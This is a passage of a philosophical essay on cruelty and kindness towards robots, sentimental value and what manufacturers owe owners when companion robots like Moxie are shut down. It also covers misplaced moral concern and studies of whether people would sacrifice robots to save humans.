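Some people who watch real robot abuse judge the abuser's character. When Yang and colleagues asked people about videos of such abuse, many who had watched someone kick a two-legged robot talked about the kicker. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" one asked. Most who had watched someone pull the legs off a spider-like robot saw no moral issue, and one wondered how many legs it could lose and still move. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how human the robots looked. But the people in the kicking videos were also laughing at the robots,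 while the person with the spider-like robot took it apart systematically, so viewers may have been judging the laughter.

The same kick can also express different things. Sparrow (2023), in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, discusses a young woman on a night out in Brisbane who kicked a robot dog in the head as it trotted towards her. He calls her impulse "quintessentially human". He also suggests that some hostility towards robots may be a sign of a healthy democracy, now that people use them for spying and policing. Someone who kicks a police robot may be expressing a dislike of surveillance, and disliking surveillance isn't a vice.

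### Sparrow's asymmetry

Sparrow thinks people can be really cruel to a robot but not really kind to one, even though the two cases seem parallel. He criticises the man with the bat, but has no inclination to praise an owner who pats his robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it in a kind voice. He thinks it is right to judge the two men differently.

His first explanation is that virtue is easier to fake than vice. Aristotle observed that there are more ways to be bad than good, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be fake than an apparent vice. Overlooking a vice also does more damage than overlooking a virtue, because a kind person will probably stay kind even if we don't notice, while a cruel person may go on being cruel. We are therefore right to be more suspicious of apparent virtue.

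Sparrow thinks this affects how we judge failed attempts. We consider attempted murder nearly as bad as murder, but we don't consider a failed attempt to do good nearly as good as a successful one. The difference is even larger when the attempt could never have succeeded. Someone who tries to poison a person with icing sugar, thinking it is arsenic, is still a would-be murderer. But if a man sends ice skates to flood victims, we start to doubt that he cared much about helping them. Similarly, cruelty to a robot shows a cruel disposition even though it can't hurt the robot, but we are less willing to call an act toward a robot kind because it can't help the robot.

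The comparison is imperfect because the poisoner believes that his victim will die, whereas the man with the bat presumably knows that the robot feels nothing. He isn't trying to hurt anyone, so his act is more like a fantasy of murder than a failed murder. Sparrow's argument therefore depends on a broader claim, that "enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical". Taken literally, this also condemns anyone who enjoys watching a villain in a film.

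Sparrow admits that his first explanation shows only why we should be slower to praise kindness to robots, not why it deserves no praise. He bases the stronger claim on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what is good in life and how to act on it in a particular situation. Practical wisdom includes knowing how the world works, and Aristotle thought that nobody could have any virtue without practical wisdom. A practically wise person knows that a robot can't benefit from kindness, so she directs her kindness to people and animals. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, since a foolish person can still be cruel.

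Some responses to robots can still show kindness. Someone who winces when a visitor kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs, though Sparrow finds it difficult to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for them. He also thinks that a person who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal may be showing it real kindness. A woman who wades into a canal at dusk to save what looks like a struggling dog has acted kindly, even if it turns out to be a robot. The same should be true of a patient with dementia who takes PARO for a living seal, since nobody could expect her to know better.

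### Coeckelbergh's reply

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) makes several objections to this asymmetry. He first grants that people may be quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, but says they *should* praise kindness more, including kindness to robots. That would be a good answer if Sparrow were only describing what people do, but he also argues that they are right to be suspicious, so Coeckelbergh needs to explain why kindness to robots deserves praise.

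Coeckelbergh's objection about knowledge is stronger. He argues that a vice involves doing wrong deliberately, so a cruel person has to know how to hurt and why it is wrong. If failing to understand the world prevents virtue, it should prevent vice too. This is partly right, since the man with the bat must at least know what cowering means. But he can enjoy the idea of suffering even when no one is suffering, while helping requires someone who can be helped.

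The asymmetry looks smaller if we compare like with like. The man with the bat causes no suffering and the owner with the treats does no good, but each may still reveal a disposition, because one enjoys apparent suffering and the other enjoys apparent contentment. Sparrow grants that kindness to a robot is "some evidence of a kind disposition". The remaining asymmetry is that a cruel disposition is bad even if it never leads to harm, whereas much of the value of a kind one lies in the help it leads people to give.

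Coeckelbergh also compares robots to flight simulators. Pilots learn real skills in a simulator, so people might learn kindness by practising on a robot. Sparrow doesn't deny that this could work, but the claim needs evidence, as does the prediction that cruelty to robots spreads. Even if it is true, practising kindness on a robot isn't the same as being kind to someone, just as landing a simulator safely doesn't bring real passengers home.

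Another objection is that Sparrow doesn't say how much illusion it takes to keep an act from being virtuous. An owner might know that his robot is a machine but wrongly think it is intelligent, when somebody is operating it by remote control. If one false belief were enough, hardly anyone could be kind even to animals. Sparrow could reply that only some beliefs matter. A man who puts out food for a stray cat isn't being kind if he has mistaken a doorstop for a cat, but he is if he is only wrong about the cat's age.

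Coeckelbergh then argues that if kindness has to benefit its recipient, Sparrow is judging it by its consequences and by the robot's properties, which virtue ethics was supposed to avoid. Sparrow can reply that kindness only has to be directed at someone who *could* benefit, whether or not it succeeds. But Coeckelbergh is right that the robot's properties matter again, because virtue ethicists have to ask whether a robot feels anything when they decide whether to praise kindness to it, even though they can condemn cruelty to it without asking.

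Finally, Coeckelbergh repeats his warning that people have often been wrong about who matters. He also asks who gets to decide what is real, since companies want customers to see a robot as a friend. But the family know about the sensor, so they needn't take a company's word about their robot dog. Coeckelbergh also warns of a bias towards humans, but Sparrow's view doesn't favour humans over animals, since Sparrow thinks people can be kind to both.

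### Consideration without rights

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, take a more generous view of robots than Sparrow. They deny that robots have rights or dignity, but they think robots deserve moral consideration because people can develop both virtues and vices in dealing with them. To explain why this applies to social robots and not to cars, they use social recognition theory, which holds that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others see and treat them. Their argument is roughly this:

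1. People learn which of their traits to strengthen partly from the recognition that others give them.
2. A social robot seems to recognise its owner as a person, and the owner responds to it as a social partner. Neither happens with a car.
3. The robot usually treats its owner as a master and never questions or judges him.
4. An owner who gets used to this may come to feel entitled to obedience and lose some of his empathy.
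5. So how people treat social robots matters morally, and they should treat them with consideration.

Cappuccio and colleagues suggest that robot servants might corrupt their owners even more than human slaves did. A slaveholder should at least have felt that his slaves called his position into question, but a robot's owner knows from the start that nobody is there to object.

The fourth step is a prediction, and they admit that the evidence for it is sparse. Even if the prediction is true, being considerate may not solve the problem. An owner who says "please" to an obedient robot still gets his way every time, and a robot that sometimes refused might do him more good. They also call robots "moral patients", but they accept that the obligations may not be owed to the robots, so they haven't shown that robots are moral patients in the usual sense.

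They consider an objection much like Sparrow's, that a wise person would see that the robot is a machine and reserve her concern for people. They reply that practical wisdom depends on trained feelings and habits, which often guide us before we have time to reflect, and so it isn't detached calculation. People who trained themselves to feel nothing for robots might damage their empathy in general.

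Miyahara and Shimizu, writing about chatbots, use the same idea of practical wisdom to reach the opposite conclusion. Aristotle held that a virtue lies between too much of something and too little, and they think that taking a chatbot's request for better treatment at face value is too much compassion. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, did this in 2022 when a chatbot produced statements about its feelings, but Miyahara and Shimizu point out that his own questions had prompted those statements. When someone asked another chatbot what it was like to be a squirrel, it generated the answer "very exciting". They think a wise person steps back from her first impression and considers what led up to the behaviour.

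She can do this without suppressing her feelings. When the family's robot dog whimpers, she may feel a pang, remember that a sensor triggered the sound, and decide not to call a vet. Cappuccio and colleagues are probably right that she shouldn't try to stop feeling these pangs, but she doesn't have to act on them.

### A test of the asymmetry

*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. The researchers prepared 40 short stories about people and robots, at ten levels of moral permissibility, with one story at each level for each of four virtues: prudence, justice, courage and temperance. In a story near the bottom of the scale, Grace trips up a robot that is cleaning a hallway and laughs when it falls. In one near the top, Emma shares her umbrella with a robot that can't get wet.

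The 146 participants, all in the United States, each read the four stories from a single level. They rated the character of the person in each story, then how permissible that person's behaviour was. If people shared Sparrow's intuition, character ratings should have fallen sharply for bad behaviour and risen only slightly for good behaviour. A cubic curve, which the researchers count as symmetrical, fitted best. It explained roughly 50 to 55 per cent of the variation in character ratings, compared with 43 to 49 per cent for a straight line. Wang and colleagues concluded that people praised kindness to robots as much as they condemned cruelty.

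However, their measure of permissibility was poor. It averaged answers about how permissible the behaviour was, how right it was, and how much blame or praise it deserved. These answers should rise and fall together, which researchers check with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. They usually want it to be at least 0.7. Here it was 0.288, so it is unclear what the average means, and all the curves depend on it.

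The shape of the curve doesn't show whether praise and blame match, either. Every cubic is symmetrical about its own central point, wherever that point falls, so a cubic can fit well even if they don't. The study also plotted one moral judgement against another. Someone who thinks sharing an umbrella with a robot has little moral importance may give it middling scores for both permissibility and character. Her answers would then lie on the same curve as everyone else's, and the asymmetry wouldn't show.

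Several of the stories also involve harm to people. In one, a man closes a lift door on a robot that is pushing a baby in a stroller, and in another, a supervisor ignores safety warnings and a robot injures a worker. Participants who condemned these characters may not have been thinking about the robots at all.

Even a perfect survey could show only what people admire, and they might admire something foolish. In the story meant to show the most admirable courage, Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm. Wang and colleagues remark that risking one's life for an inanimate object may be reckless. This is very close to Sparrow's point about practical wisdom, and a high average rating for Zoe wouldn't refute it.

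### The tester and the player

A tester kicks a walking robot a hundred times a day so that engineers can improve its balance. Cappuccio and colleagues excuse a worker with this job because he has no social relationship with the robots and his work requires him not to form one. His purpose is a better excuse than his detachment, because he still wouldn't be cruel if he had grown fond of one prototype, given it a name, and winced whenever he kicked it. He would be trying to make the robot steadier and would happily let a machine do the kicking.

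His purpose may not be obvious to someone watching. CNNMoney describes the Boston Dynamics employees as "gleefully smiling" while Spot caught its balance. If they were smiling because it stayed on its feet, they were proud of their work, which is different from hoping to see it hurt.

A player who kicks a robot dog for fun might enjoy the noise and the tumbling, as people enjoy knocking down skittles. Or he might enjoy the fact that it seems to be in pain. Even that may not make him cruel, since many people who enjoy gruesome films would be appalled to see the same things happen in real life.

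It would help to know how the man who enjoys kicking the robot dog would react if he learned that it could feel the kicks. If he would be horrified and stop, his pleasure depends on nobody getting hurt, and is at worst in poor taste. If he would carry on, or enjoy it more, he is already cruel, even though the robot can't suffer. This test is narrower than Sparrow's claim about enjoying representations. By this test, the man with the bat is still cruel if he would rather be beating a real dog. We don't need the test to judge the owner of the two butlers if his contempt for black people is real, even though the butler is artificial.

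Outsiders can rarely apply the test with confidence, and the player himself may not know the answer. That is a reason to be slower to condemn people than many commenters on the Spot video were. Cappuccio and colleagues likewise refuse to list forbidden acts. They would judge a man who tortures robots for pleasure differently from one who does the same in a supervised programme to overcome his violent tendencies.

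### Whether virtue requires kindness to robots

The visitor has a reason not to kick the family's robot dog if he would enjoy it because the dog seems to be in pain. This reason applies even if nobody else is home and the kick wouldn't affect how he treats anyone later. But the reason is a flaw in his character, and it doesn't show that he would wrong the dog by kicking it.

There is no matching duty of virtue to be kind to the robot dog, because failing to be kind is a fault only when someone could benefit from kindness. An owner who never pats his robot dog, keeps it in a cupboard and eventually sells it for parts isn't necessarily cold or mean. He would be both if he neglected a real dog, which would be lonely and hungry.

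The family aren't foolish to pat their robot dog and wish it goodnight if they enjoy it. Sparrow calls acting out good behaviour with robots "at best morally neutral", and many harmless pleasures are morally neutral. The habit would become a failing if they gave the robot attention that a neglected child or a real dog needed.

Affection can change what an act reveals about someone. If a girl who has loved her robot dog since she was small smashed it for a laugh, her parents would worry more than if a stranger had done it, because she would have had to overcome years of affection. But if she had outgrown it and left it out for recycling, they could infer no more about her character than if she had given away her old teddy bear.

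## What is owed to the people who love a robot

A girl who has outgrown her robot dog can put it out for recycling without wronging anyone. If her brother puts it out while she still loves it, she has a real complaint, because he got rid of something he knew mattered to her. She has this complaint even though the dog feels nothing, and even if he meant to help by making room for her new desk.

Someone can have such a complaint without owning the robot. Suppose a care home owns a PARO robot seal, and one resident has held it every afternoon for two years. If the manager throws it out to save space, that resident loses the most, while the home loses nothing it wanted to keep.

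### Sentimental value

The girl may well refuse an identical new dog. Kate Darling, writing for the RSPCA, mentions Roomba owners who turn down a new replacement, even though it would clean better, and ask the company to repair and return their own "Meryl Sweep".

Fletcher (2009) says in *Sentimental Value* that a thing has sentimental value if it is valuable for its own sake because of certain connections. For example, it may have belonged to someone we love, or we may have used it during an important experience. A grandmother's necklace has sentimental value that an identical one from a shop wouldn't have.

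To value something for its own sake, in this sense, is to value it as an end and not just as a means. Valuing something this way doesn't give it moral status. A man may treasure his dead father's letters for their own sake, but he doesn't wrong the letters if he burns them.

Some philosophers have doubted that connections could give a thing this kind of value. G. E. Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value depended only on what it was like in itself, which would make the two necklaces equally valuable. Christine Korsgaard replied that Moore had confused the question of whether we value a thing as an end or as a means with the question of whether its value comes from the thing itself or from its relations to other things. *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016) gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which seems valuable as an end because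 of its history. Miles Tucker argues that the standard accounts of such value can't accommodate the pen.

Fletcher argues that keepsakes are more than a means to pleasant memories. If they were only that, people would swap them for anything that produced more pleasure, and would have no reason to regret it. But people usually refuse such swaps, and when they do give a keepsake up, their regret seems reasonable. People also keep a dead friend's belongings even when looking at them hurts.

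Robots can pass these tests. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-year study of 19 families who had robots that helped children to read. Eighteen families kept the robot after the children had outgrown it. They gave it a place in the home and went on charging it, which people don't usually do with old gadgets they keep.

The family's robot dog fits Fletcher's definition easily, because it has been part of their life together for five years. The definition doesn't require a bond between the dog and the family, since the family's ties to one another are enough. The definition fits less well when a man buys a robot dog and lives alone with it. But Gaïa Vu Ngoc observes in *On Sentimental Value* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that things can also become precious because they belonged to a period of someone's life, even one that seemed unremarkable at the time.

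Vu Ngoc also imagines Jeanne, who is attached to things that don't merit attachment, such as mementoes of a morally reprehensible person she loves. On one theory, these things have no sentimental value, because it isn't fitting for Jeanne to value them. Vu Ngoc finds this hard to accept. But even if the theory is right, a guest who secretly clears out Jeanne's boxes of these things wrongs her. So it would be wrong to destroy robot pets even if Sparrow is right that the people who love them are deluded.

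### Warren's principle and its limits

The philosopher Mary Anne Warren proposed the more general principle that we should, within limits, respect one another's views about what has moral status. Her reason was that it is hard to respect people without also respecting, to some degree, the things they give strong moral status. When the Taliban dynamited the Buddhas of Bamiyan in 2001, for example, they wronged the people who held the statues sacred, whether or not the statues mattered for their own sake.

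Under this principle, we should consider other people's reasons fairly, but we don't have to agree with them. Warren thought we could reject attributions that are irrational or cruel, that conflict with the rights of people or animals, or that damage communities.

If the parents say, "We know it's a machine, but we love it," they aren't attributing moral status to the dog, so the principle doesn't strictly apply. The visitor should leave the dog alone simply because they love it. If they know about the sensor but still insist that the dog can be wronged, he may decide that their view is irrational. That doesn't entitle him to kick the dog, just as a guest who doesn't believe his host's horseshoe brings luck isn't entitled to throw it away.

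The limit about rights matters more when a man builds a robot that looks like his ex-partner and falls in love with it. The ex-partner has a strong claim to have it taken apart, and his affection doesn't override that claim.

What we owe also depends on how much we would have to give up to show respect. The visitor gives up nothing by not kicking the dog. If the family asked him to whisper while it "slept", he might humour them for an evening, but he wouldn't wrong them by declining. Fletcher thinks that we may only have to avoid damaging or destroying other people's keepsakes, and that we needn't pay to repair them.

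### What the visitor would have to pay

Suppose the visitor smashes the family's robot dog, which would sell for $50 second-hand, and gives them $50. That doesn't make up for their loss, and neither would buying them a new one. Sweeney points out that the law punishes a bicycle thief the same way however much the owner loved the bicycle, but leaves open whether "killing" a beloved robot is worse than property damage.

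Courts have faced a similar problem with pets. American courts generally treat a pet as property and base damages on its market value, which is close to nothing for an old mongrel. In 1963 the Texas Supreme Court let a woman recover the sentimental value of family heirlooms she had lost in a fire. Fifty years later, the same court refused to compensate a family for losing their dog's companionship after an animal shelter put the dog down by mistake. It held that this loss differed from the sentimental value of an heirloom.

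A robot dog would be hard for that court to classify, because it has little resale value, like many heirlooms, but the family would miss its company, as they would miss a pet's. Courts have good reasons to be cautious about either kind of claim, since grief is hard to price and easy to exaggerate. But a legal limit on damages doesn't show that the family has lost only $50. Morally, the visitor owes them an apology and, if the dog is repairable, the cost of repairing it, even if a new one would be cheaper.

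### When companies end support

An owner is much more likely to lose a robot because the company behind it stops supporting it than because a visitor smashes it, which rarely happens.

Sony ended its original aibo line in 2006 and stopped supporting it in 2014. *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* (Donath, 2018) describes how private repairers then took over, including a former Sony engineer who said "repair" was the wrong word because owners thought of the robots as family. As spares ran out, the repairers took parts from "deceased" robots. In 2015 a 450-year-old temple in Chiba Prefecture held a funeral for 19 aibos, each tagged with its home town and its family's name.

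The head priest said that the rite would let the robots' souls leave their bodies. But people can take part without believing that a robot had a mind. Donath connects the funerals with *kuyō*, Japanese farewell rites that express gratitude to useful objects, including broken sewing needles. She also notes that the robots, unlike the needles, were designed to seem conscious.

Some people found the aibo funerals silly or offensive. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes grief for artificial companions as "disenfranchised", meaning that other people don't recognise it and discourage the mourner from showing it. Friends can recognise the grief and let the mourner show it without pretending that the robot has died.

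Jibo was a talking household robot that looked like a jointed desk lamp. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* reports that Jibos said goodbye to their owners in March 2019, only 18 months after the product's launch. The robots announced that their servers would soon be shut down, and they performed a last dance. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) quotes the speech, which included the line "I've really enjoyed our time together."

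Moxie was a robot meant to teach children social skills. Its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024. In its *Closing FAQs*, the company told parents that the robot would probably stop working within days and that it could offer no refunds or repairs. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service without notice, so it said it was giving this warning "as a courtesy". It did include a letter to help parents explain the news to their children.

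Moxie had cost $799, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reports that some customers angrily demanded refunds and that videos of crying children saying goodbye spread on social media. In one video, described in CCCB Lab's *Technogrief*, a father tells his daughter that the company has run out of money and that she should play with Moxie as much as she can.

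Embodied had also told parents that Moxie could not run without the company's servers. But before it shut them down at the end of January 2025, it released software that let the robot run without them. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install an update before the deadline, offered no technical support and referred them to a Reddit group. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) conclude in *Rip Moxie* that the shutdown left parents with the emotional, technical and communicative burdens. A new company, Moxie Robots, says it has acquired the rights to the robot but not the old data, so a revived Moxie will not remember the child.

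Two more makers have failed since then. Aldebaran, which made the Nao and Pepper robots used in several of the experiments on hesitation, collapsed in 2025, and *What Happens When Robots Die?* reported that its customers didn't know what support they would get. *Boston Dynamics spinoff looks to build robots for entertainment* (Popa, 2026) reported that a buyer from Shenzhen took the company over that year. A company's failure doesn't have to disable its robots if they can run without it. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, but Fortune told owners that their vacuum cleaners should still work.

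### What manufacturers owe

A firm that stores people's family photographs may go out of business, but it should let customers collect their photographs first, because it invited them to entrust it with something precious that only it can return. The maker of a companion robot is in much the same position if the robot depends on its servers. The maker also encouraged the attachment. Yang and colleagues quote the slogan "always patient, always present" as typical of how companies market such robots to parents.

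A clause in the small print of the terms of service is a poor excuse for disappointing expectations that the company's advertising created. Customers accepted those terms, which may settle what the company owes them legally, but the children never agreed to anything.

A better reply is that a bankrupt company can't keep its servers running. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children upset by Moxie's shutdown, then asked who was responsible and whether the service should have to continue. Participants split almost evenly on the second question. Many opponents asked who would pay for it, while others thought the attachment was unhealthy or that children have to learn about loss. The study didn't measure what the families wanted, and the video may have made participants more sympathetic. But the question about money is a good one, because nobody has a duty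 to do what they can't.

The company therefore has to meet most of its duty before it runs out of money. Participants' most common suggestion was to build robots whose basic functions work offline. Yang and colleagues also propose that companies plan for continuity before they sell anything, for example through insurance or money held in escrow. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that companies could avoid much of the harm by planning for the end of a product and telling users about it. If a company can't afford any of this, it should at least warn parents before they buy.

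Owners need months of notice before a robot stops working, if possible, rather than days. If there is a way to keep the robot running, a family can also choose when to stop. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who ended a relationship with an AI companion themselves showed more closure. That finding is about chatbots, but a child might also cope better with packing a robot away than with watching it go silent.

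The company shouldn't make the ending sadder than it has to be. One participant in the Moxie survey complained that the robot was "coded to more or less simulate death" and called this a choice. Jibo's farewell was charming, but a machine that says it enjoyed its time with a child encourages her to believe it is losing something. This matters more because families increasingly use robot companions as therapy for autistic children, according to Longreads' (2026) introduction to a report by Sara Harrison.

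A company can't keep repairing its robots forever. Sony's eight years of support after it discontinued the line seem reasonable, and a company that stops doing repairs can publish its manuals so that others can take over. Strangers may not have to pay to maintain a family's keepsake, but Fletcher allows that someone else might have to, and a manufacturer that has profited from the attachment is an obvious candidate.

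It is harder to decide what a company should do with the data. Embodied promised that when it dissolved, it would delete the children's data or pass it to a buyer, if there was one. Deletion protects a child's privacy, but it also erases much of what made the robot hers. The company could have offered each family a copy and then deleted its own.

### Robots this duty doesn't protect

Nobody loves the robot dog in the warehouse, so its owner can scrap it without wronging anyone in this way. The family's robot dog also loses its protection if they all stop caring about it, unless somebody has made a promise about it. If the whole family has died, the visitor can wrong them only by going against wishes they left behind.

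The duty also doesn't stop owners from mistreating a robot that no one else loves. Parents who own the family's robot dog can wrong their daughter by smashing it, because she loves it. But a man who lives alone and beats a robot dog that nobody else cares about deprives no one else of something they love, even if he is fond of it himself and regrets the beating later.

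## The risk of misplaced moral concern

A man who lives alone may wrong nobody else by beating his robot dog or by pampering it. But buying it a heated basket or staying in on Saturdays so that it won't be lonely becomes a moral problem if somebody else needed the money or his company.

Having moral concern for something means caring about its welfare, for its own sake, when deciding what to do. The concern is misplaced if the thing's moral status warrants none, or less than we give it. Affection alone isn't misplaced moral concern. A family can love their robot dog, and miss it while it is away for repair, without believing that it needs anything. They go wrong if they weigh its imagined needs against someone's real ones.

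People might care too much even about a robot that could feel. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a sentient AI that has the abilities and interests of a mouse, but whose design leads people to think it has those of a human. Its owners would be right to care about it, but not as much as they would about an adult human.

### A repair bill and a toothache

Schwitzgebel and Sebo give the example of a parent who wants to buy luxury features for a chatbot companion with money that should go to the children's emergency dental care. The family with the robot dog could face the same choice.

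Suppose a family with a robot dog has $1,200 to spare this year. The dog's subscription costs $360, a new hip motor $500, and a package of extra tricks $240, for a total of $1,100. Then the older child gets an infected tooth, and the dentist wants $700. If the family have already paid for everything the dog seems to need, they have $100 left and are $600 short. If they have paid only for the subscription, they can pay the dentist and have $140 left, but the dog will limp through the winter.

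The robot dog's limp may be bad for the younger child, who hates to see it, but it isn't bad for the dog. Her distress counts, though for less than her brother's infection. Parents who spend money on the motor first might be giving too much weight to their daughter's feelings, which is poor judgement about people, or they might be trying to spare the dog discomfort, which is misplaced moral concern. They would spend the same money either way, so their spending alone can't show which mistake they made.

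A holiday could also have used up the money for the dentist, but a holiday is easier to cancel. Parents who believe they owe the dog a new motor will feel that they are choosing between two dependants. They may choose correctly and still feel bad about it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo also count this as a harm, mentioning "excessive feelings of loss or regret when good choices are made".

Grief over a robot can be a response to a real loss, because its owners valued it, but guilt about neglecting a robot is misplaced, because nobody was neglected. A woman who cuts short a visit to her sister because her robot dog has been alone since breakfast loses an hour with her sister and gains only relief from a groundless worry. Explaining this to her may not help much if she feels guilty whether or not she thinks the guilt is justified.

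### Who controls the robot

The robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz warns in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* that a bond with a robot runs only one way, whereas in most friendships each person can be hurt by the other and knows it. His example is a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses its owner's trust to sell her things. Empathy and guilt, which the robot lacks, would normally stop a friend from doing this.

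A robot's manufacturer could manipulate an owner's feelings more easily than a hacker could. According to heise online, whining sounds, sad eyes and trembling arms are enough for a robot to manipulate people. A company could have a robot dog do all three in the week before the owner's subscription runs out.

Companies already make money from love that isn't misplaced. Literary Hub's *On what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future* mentions grain-free pet food, which carries dangers that many buyers don't know about, and dolphin therapy for children, which may not work. A pet food company can't make a healthy dog whimper, but a robot's maker controls the thing the customer loves, so it can make the robot seem to need something and then charge for providing it. Even an owner who understands this may still pay to stop the whimpering.

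Scheutz thinks that one-sided bonds with robots could do enormous damage, and possibly even destroy human societies. A robot making a dishonest sales pitch is weak evidence for such an extreme prediction. He suggests requiring complex robots to have mechanisms for processing emotion, which could become the basis for real feelings about themselves and others. But a hacker who can make a robot recommend products might also be able to switch off its guilt. And if the mechanisms did lead to real feelings, owners would have a robot that could suffer, and would owe it the moral concern they can now safely withhold.

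### Bryson's case for robots as tools

Joanna Bryson argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that companies should build and sell robots as servants, not companions. She uses "slaves" to mean servants you own, not people you own, and says that having servants is good as long as nobody is dehumanised. The title undermines her argument, because a slave is a person who has been wronged, and she doesn't want people to think of robots that way.

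Bryson worries about misplaced moral concern mainly because people have only so much time, money and attention. She would judge a bond with a robot by how much of these the owner gives it, what he gives up to do so, and whether the benefits outweigh the losses to him and anyone else affected. She accepts that isolated old people are healthier with a companion such as a dog, and that becoming very attached to a robot might sometimes do good. A care home resident who would otherwise spend the afternoon alone gives up very little by holding PARO.

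Bryson is more worried about people who have company available and choose the robot because it is easier. An owner can erase a robot's record of an embarrassing moment, or turn it off without asking when he wants to go to bed early. She also worries that when people treat a machine as responsible for what it does, the company behind it escapes responsibility. If a robot dog trips a grandmother and the family scold the dog, they may not think of complaining to the firm that made it.

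She doesn't mind if people name their robots or pet them. She points out that some people talk to their plants and come to no harm, because their neighbours and relatives know that plants don't understand. She wants most people to know that robots are just machines, and to spend time and money on them "as is appropriate to their utility, but not much more". This limit seems too strict if utility means the jobs a robot does. It would rule out paying more to repair an old robot than to replace it, although owners can have good sentimental reasons to do that. A better limit would be what the robot's value *to people* can justify, which still puts the tooth before the hip motor.

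Bryson's general rule, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, is that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." Most of the duties in her account fall on builders, who should make sure that owners never owe their robots anything. A robot could, for example, detect and report rough treatment without minding it. She also wants builders to avoid humanlike shapes where they can, mass-produce the bodies and back up each robot's memory somewhere else, so that nobody would have to "hesitate an instant" when choosing whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building.

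Backups would help the family, since a new body with the old memories would still have a record of which child likes to play in the garden. But the family might miss the old body's scuffed paint. And a backup lasts only as long as someone stores it, as Moxie's owners found out, so Bryson's proposal works better if owners can also keep a copy at home.

Bryson's advice is hardest to apply to robots that are useful *because* people grow fond of them. PARO, for example, would be a worse tool if it didn't invite affection. Her slogan makes no exception for such robots, although her own weighing of benefits and drawbacks allows for one.

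### Sparing a robot at people's expense

Psychologists can help answer whether anyone really would hesitate outside the burning building. LMU Munich's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) describes research led by Sari Nijssen of Radboud University and Markus Paulus of LMU. Participants faced imaginary dilemmas in which they could save a group of injured people by sacrificing one individual. This individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was obviously a machine. *Feeling with a robot* explains that a participant who did nothing left the individual unharmed and let the group die.

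The researchers also varied whether the description of the individual was neutral or gave it human qualities. *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, reports that participants sacrificed robots more often than humans, but that some wouldn't sacrifice even a robot. They were less willing to sacrifice a robot when the description made it seem human. In a second experiment, stories about a robot's feelings had a larger effect than stories about its ability to act on its own initiative. According to LMU, many people who heard about a robot's emotional qualities said they would sacrifice the injured humans to spare it.

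This may be less alarming than it sounds, because some of the stories described the robot as having experiences and thoughts of its own. Participants who accepted such a story were weighing a group of people against one being that could feel. Letting the group die might still be wrong, but concern for the robot wasn't misplaced within the story. The dilemma was also set up so that the robot survived if participants did nothing. Many people are reluctant to kill one person to save several, and participants may have felt some of that reluctance about sacrificing the robot.

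A later experiment didn't find the same effect. *Sacrificing the One for the Many* (2020) showed online participants a picture of a human, a dog or a human-looking robot, with either a neutral or a humanising description, and gave them two dilemmas. The humanising description made no significant difference. People were more likely to sacrifice the robot than the human, and they spared the dog about as often as the human. They seem to have distinguished living from non-living things, roughly as someone worried about misplaced concern would want.

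Young children may make a similar distinction, though less firmly. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, showed Chinese preschoolers pictures of a vehicle heading towards one or more figures, and asked whether they would press a switch to send it towards others. Some figures had behaved well and others badly. Children who saved a badly behaved human thought this more appropriate than children who saved a badly behaved robot did, but they made no such distinction between well-behaved humans and well-behaved robots. The task compared accidents involving humans with accidents involving robots and didn't ask children to choose between the two, so this doesn't mean they would value a good robot's life as much as a good person's.

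All these choices were imaginary. *Moral Concern for AI* describes a game played for real money, though with a chatbot rather than a robot. In each of three rounds, 498 Americans could earn a small bonus by harming OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would then vividly simulate suffering. If they refrained, it simulated gratitude. Most participants doubted that an AI can suffer, yet on average they harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds and gave up the bonus in the rest.

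Perhaps the participants thought it wasn't worth taking the risk for such a small sum, or just didn't want to read the screams. Either would be reasonable, and only they lost anything. It would be more worrying if they gave up someone else's money or a large sum, but we can't tell from the game whether they would.

Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, points out that in a real emergency a driver may have seconds to decide what to hit, and that robots are becoming harder to tell from people. He argues that someone who hesitates to sacrifice a robot could be committing a crime, because the law puts human life first and can require people to protect it. He suggests that manufacturers might have to mark robots so that people can recognise them quickly. Marking would help a driver who mistakes a robot for a pedestrian, but not one who knows it's a robot and still can't bring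 himself to hit it.

Mamak also asks what the main theories of moral status imply about such cases. On Kant's approach, the human clearly comes first, because only the human has direct moral status. Mamak finds the relational view the least clear, because it offers little guidance when a robot's standing conflicts with a person's life. He thinks it probably favours humans, because their relationships create the standing. A serious objection to this view is that, if relationships create standing, a father who runs past a trapped stranger to rescue the family's robot dog seems to have some justification.

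Pity for a robot could do harm even when no one chooses the robot over a person. The colonel who stopped the mine-clearing test did so out of pity, and on a real minefield the same pity might have meant sending in a soldier instead. *Caring About Robots* concludes that it may be unwise to paint a cute face on a bomb-disposal robot.

### Whether concern runs out

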